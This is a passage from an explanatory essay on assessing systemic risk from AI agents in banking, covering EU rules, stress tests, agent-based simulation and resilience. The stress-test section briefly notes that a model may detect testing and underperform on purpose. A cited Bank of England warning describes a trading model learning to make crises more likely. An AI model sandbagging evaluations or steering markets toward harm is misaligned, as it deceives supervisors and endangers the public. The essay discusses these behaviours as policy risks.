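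These groups campaign for stricter rules, so they had some reason to stress the gaps. But anyone can easily check that the data are missing, and researchers have raised related objections. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University cites a 2025 critique by Kieslich and colleagues of risk assessment under both EU laws. They argue that current practice relies too much on developers' views, leaves out the people affected and cannot account for broader systemic factors.

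Comparing reports is also difficult. Hacker and colleagues describe what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call a convergence problem, in which computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers can each model the same systemic risk legitimately but get incompatible results. Neither platforms nor regulators have a principled way to choose between them. If supplier A rated its risk "moderate" and supplier B rated its own "high", the AI Office could not conclude that supplier B's model was more dangerous, because supplier B might only have assessed its risk more honestly.

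The reports are still useful because they record which risks a company considered. After an accident, investigators can use them to find out whether the company overlooked the hazard or knew about it and did too little. The reports are much weaker as estimates of the total risk, partly because each company covers only its own service.

### No firm sees the whole network

Article 55 asks for an assessment at EU level, but a supplier has no view of the whole EU. The Code half admits this. It asks providers to document how their model fits into larger AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". For the ten banks, the information might be spread out like this:

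| | How supplier A's model behaves | Which banks use it | The agents' instructions | Loans between the banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier A | Knows in detail | Knows its own seven customers | May know some | Does not know |
| One bank | Knows from use | Knows only about itself | Knows its own | Knows its own |
| AI Office | Has the supplier's report | May know some | Does not know | Does not know |
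| Banking supervisor | Does not know | Knows if banks must tell her | Knows if she asks | Knows |

Calculating the gain of the feedback loop requires the last two columns for all ten banks. A bank that knows only how much its own agent holds back cannot tell whether the gain is 0.5 or 1.1, however carefully it assesses that agent.

The banks could share their instructions with one another, but the instructions show how each bank treats a competitor in trouble and would help a criminal set off the loop. Suppliers have similar reasons to keep their customer lists private. The firms that have the missing information mostly lack a reason to combine it.

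### Should firms assess systemic risk at all?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends that deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, assess the risks of their specific uses and leave systemic risks to others. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would start from the ways a patient could be harmed and work backwards to the causes. It would not have to consider every risk AI poses to society, most of which it can't influence.

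The essay argues that companies may each reduce the hazards of their own component and still fail to reduce the harm. It compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Attention afterwards focused on the broken levees, and the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees don't fix, had also contributed to the deaths.

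The essay also gives reasons to doubt that companies are the right assessors. It uses four criteria from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to act. Companies tend to have the capacity and much of the technical expertise, but they lack independence and represent few of the people at risk. The work could be divided among several groups. For sexual images made or shared without consent, for example, organisations that compile training data can remove the images from it, developers can block them in a model's output, non-profit groups that work with victims can identify them, and payment firms can stop serving the sites that sell them.

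Hacker and colleagues instead want to broaden systemic risk assessments. They argue that both EU laws overlook interactions between AI agents, and that the assessments should explicitly cover collective harms. In the case of the ten banks, an assessment limited to one bank's own use would miss the feedback loop.

Incentives strengthen Hacker and colleagues' case. Suppose the loop would cost the ten banks €1 billion in total, shared equally, and one bank could lower the loop's yearly probability by half a percentage point by changing its agent. The change would reduce the ten banks' combined expected losses by €5 million a year, but the bank making it would save only €500,000 of that. If the change costs €1 million a year, a bank that considers only its own losses will reasonably decide against it.

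However, telling that bank to assess systemic risk would not give it the other banks' data. It would probably write a few general paragraphs about contagion, much like the platforms. It seems better to make firms report the facts that only they know, such as which model they use and how long they can manage without it, and to have a public body assess the whole system and set rules for each firm. The Knight essay's first recommendation, that policymakers map the whole system around a harm, fits this division. The two positions differ less than they seem to, provided that a public body actually does its part, because nobody would be looking for the loop if deployers stopped assessing systemic risks before anyone else had started.

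Model suppliers differ because they know things about their models that nobody else can find out. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop leaned towards having developers build at least the baseline risk models and outside evaluators check, challenge or extend them with independent information. They added that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

### Bodies that can see across firms

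Banking supervisors in the EU already have part of the information they need. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The authorities used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025. The ten banks' supervisor could learn from such registers that seven of the banks use supplier A, but not what instructions the agents have.

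New York may be unusually well placed to assess AI risks across firms. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department could therefore receive a developer's incident report and know which of its banks might depend on that developer. This would require two offices to share information, which the Act may or may not bring about.

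At EU level, the AI Office receives reports on all the most advanced models. To support the office, the European Commission has set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and a tool through which companies that build on a model can report the model's provider. The panel held its first meeting just before enforcement began. A shortage of staff may be the main constraint. The Knight essay cites an estimate by Stein and colleagues that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could need hundreds of employees just to audit AI models.

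Companies may hesitate to tell a regulator about a danger they have not yet fixed, since the report could be used against them. The workshop's participants discussed legal protection for honest reports and tiered disclosure, in which the public would see broad findings and trusted technical bodies would see the details. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA set up because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. An AI version would be most useful for near misses, which banks may not be legally required to report and would not want to publicise.

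Another precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independently built models and publishes a common assessment. According to Jackson and colleagues, its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments, and it has tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. AI developers and their host countries would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. The panel also took decades to build its methods and authority, but an AI risk model can be out of date within months.

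In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

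### A stress test, step by step

A stress test estimates how firms or a whole sector would fare under a specified severe shock. It can be run without knowing how likely the shock is, which makes it attractive when any probability would be a guess. The ten banks' supervisor could run one as follows.

1. *She chooses a scenario.* Supplier A's model is down from 9:00 to 15:00. On a normal day, each bank pays €10 million an hour to each of the nine others, or €90 million an hour in total.
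2. *Each bank answers for itself, assuming that the others carry on as usual.* Five of supplier A's seven customers can screen payments by hand for four hours. They would stop paying at 13:00, and each would delay €180 million. The other two can manage for eight hours. They and the three customers of supplier B report no effect.
3. *She works out what the answers mean together.* From 13:00, each of the five working banks still pays out €90 million an hour but receives only €40 million. Supplier B's customers have €80 million each in spare cash, which runs out at 14:36, so they stop paying too. The remaining two banks have €150 million each. They lose €112 million by 15:00 and keep going.
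4. *She shows the banks this result and asks what they would do.* The five working banks reply that they would hold all payments to the five that have stopped. Each then pays and receives €40 million an hour, so none of them runs out of cash.

| Stage of the test | Banks that stop paying altogether | Payments delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate answers, added up | 5 | €900 million |
| Missing payments passed on | 8 | About €1 billion |
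| Working banks hold payments to the five | 5 | €1.4 billion |

Supplier B's customers were wrong to report no effect because each had assumed that the other banks would keep paying, though the answer was sensible for an outage at a company they don't use. In the last row, holding payments, the habit behind the feedback loop, keeps three banks from running out of cash but increases delayed payments by about 40%. Banning holds would therefore have made this scenario worse for those three banks. A supervisor might instead require all of supplier A's customers to be able to screen by hand for at least six hours, which would prevent every delay in the table.

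In an ordinary stress test, managers say what they would do, but they may act differently in a real crisis. Where banks use AI agents, the supervisor could reduce this problem by having the banks run those agents on the scenario and record the result. This works only if the agents behave in the test as they would in use. A model may instead notice that it is being tested and underperform, which the EU's Code lists as a form of deception.

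The Bank of England ran a large test of this kind, called the system-wide exploratory scenario, and published the results in November 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms said how they would respond to a sudden shock in financial markets, and the Bank repeated the exercise after telling them the combined effect of their first answers. The Bank found that some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend, which neither side could have discovered alone. The scenario did not involve AI, but the same procedure would suit an outage at an AI supplier.

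### The record of bank stress tests

Stress tests of whole financial systems failed to reveal the weaknesses that led to the 2008 financial crisis. In Iceland, for example, the International Monetary Fund wrote in the summer of 2008 that stress tests suggested the banking system was resilient, but the country's three largest banks collapsed that October. *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, a 2012 review by Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis, concluded that such tests are poorly suited to giving early warning in calm times.

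A calm period encourages mild scenarios because severe ones look far-fetched. A model built on data from that period also reproduces the calm. Many early tests also left out how banks and markets react to one another, much like step 2 of the example without steps 3 and 4.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage firms that the government took over in September 2008, had a regulator whose rules included a detailed stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identifies two specific mistakes in that test. The regulator never updated the test's statistical model while the rule was in force, even though the mortgage market was changing, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each mistake made the predicted losses much too low. The first is a warning for AI, which might change as much in a few months as the mortgage market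 did in several years.

Borio and colleagues are more positive about tests during a crisis. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The crisis was already under way, so the regulators did not have to imagine the shock. Most observers credit this exercise with helping to restore confidence, since investors could see how large the losses might be and that the banks would have the capital to cover them.

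For AI, this suggests using stress tests to find weak points and giving little weight to a pass. If the ten banks fail the outage test, the supervisor has found a definite weakness. If they pass, she knows only that they can probably withstand a six-hour outage, assuming they described their backups accurately.

### Simulating the banks' agents

A stress test with two rounds of questions can capture one or two reactions, but if agents react to one another every second, the supervisor needs a computer simulation. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling as an option for risks that static models handle badly. It simulates many actors (people, firms or AI systems) that follow their own rules and respond to one another. The modeller specifies what each actor knows and does, introduces a shock, and runs the simulation.

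In a very simple version for the ten banks, each agent's only rule is to stop paying once a certain number of other banks are late. The first agent's threshold is one late bank, the next agent's is two, and so on up to nine. Then the tenth bank pays late for an unrelated reason.

- In round 1, the most nervous agent sees one late bank and stops.
- In round 2, the next agent sees two late banks and stops.
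- The same thing happens in every round until all ten banks have stopped, after round 9.

If the most nervous agent were slightly calmer and stopped paying only after two banks were late instead of one, it would see only one late bank and keep paying, and so would everyone else. The average number of late banks that an agent tolerates would barely change, from 5 to 5.1, but one bank would be late instead of ten. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an example about riots. A model based on the average agent would give nearly the same answer in both cases, so it would be badly wrong in one of them.

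The supervisor would not know every agent's limit, so she would run the simulation thousands of times with different limits. If each of the nine limits is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, nobody reacts to the late bank in about 35% of runs, and all ten banks stop in about 26%. If an outage at supplier A makes its seven customers late at once, all ten stop in 96% of runs. A formula could give these figures for rules this simple, but a simulation becomes necessary once agents also consider how much cash they have, who owes them money and the time of day.

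The supervisor can also try out policies that would be dangerous to test on real banks. If she forbids agents to react until at least two banks are late, a single late bank can no longer start the cascade. But the rule makes almost no difference when supplier A's outage stops seven banks at once, so she would need another safeguard against that kind of shock.

All of this depends on the rules the modeller writes down. Nobody has measured how many late banks a real payment agent would tolerate, and the assumption that every limit from 1 to 9 is equally likely only keeps the example simple. A modeller with enough adjustable rules can also reproduce almost any past event, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that the model is right. Like a network model, a simulation also doesn't show how likely the initial shock is.

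A partial remedy is to put the actual AI agents into the simulation, as Hansen and Lee did with language models in their trading experiment. This replaces guesses about the agents' rules with observations of their behaviour. After every major update, the supervisor would have to repeat the work with the cooperation of ten banks and two suppliers. It would still have to guess how employees who override the agents would behave.

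### Resilience before prediction

Some writers would put less effort into predicting failures and more into resilience, the ability to cope with them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that anticipation works well for dangers people understand, but that a society handles uncertain dangers better by keeping resources in reserve and learning from small failures. For the ten banks, resilience might mean having staff who can screen payments by hand, spare cash, and a switch that turns off every agent at once.

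The best argument for this approach is that a single backup helps against many causes. Suppose that teams for manual screening cost the banks €2 million a year and would save €400 million whenever the agents fail. They are worth the money if the chance of a failure is above

2 / 400 = 0.5% per year

An outage, a faulty update, a cyberattack and a legal dispute with the supplier might each have a chance of 0.2%. No single one of these justifies the teams, but their combined chance of about 0.8% does. Causes that nobody has thought of strengthen the case, because the backup also works against many of them.

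The calculation also shows that investing in resilience still requires prediction. If the combined chance were 0.05%, the teams would cost ten times what they save. The banks don't need a precise probability, but they need to judge whether it is above or below 0.5%, and they could easily get that wrong.

Resilience has other drawbacks. Staff who screen payments by hand once a year will be slow at it, so banks would need regular drills. Spare cash earns less than loans do. A switch that turns off all the agents can itself fail, or an attacker can use it. Manual screening helps only when somebody notices that the agents have failed, so it would do little about an agent that releases fraudulent payments unnoticed for months. Competition discourages all these measures, because a bank without them has lower costs in every year in which nothing goes wrong.

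Hacker and colleagues mention guidelines from the International Risk Governance Council that favour preparing for shocks and adapting along the way. They consider these a valuable starting point but think assessors first have to describe how AI systems are likely to fail. That seems right for choosing between backups, since an outage calls for a substitute and a wrong answer calls for a check. Describing likely failures matters most when the harm is irreversible. The banks can recover from a few hours of disruption and learn from it, but a society cannot plan to learn from its first engineered pandemic, so prevention has to come first for harms of that kind, even if the estimates behind it are poor.
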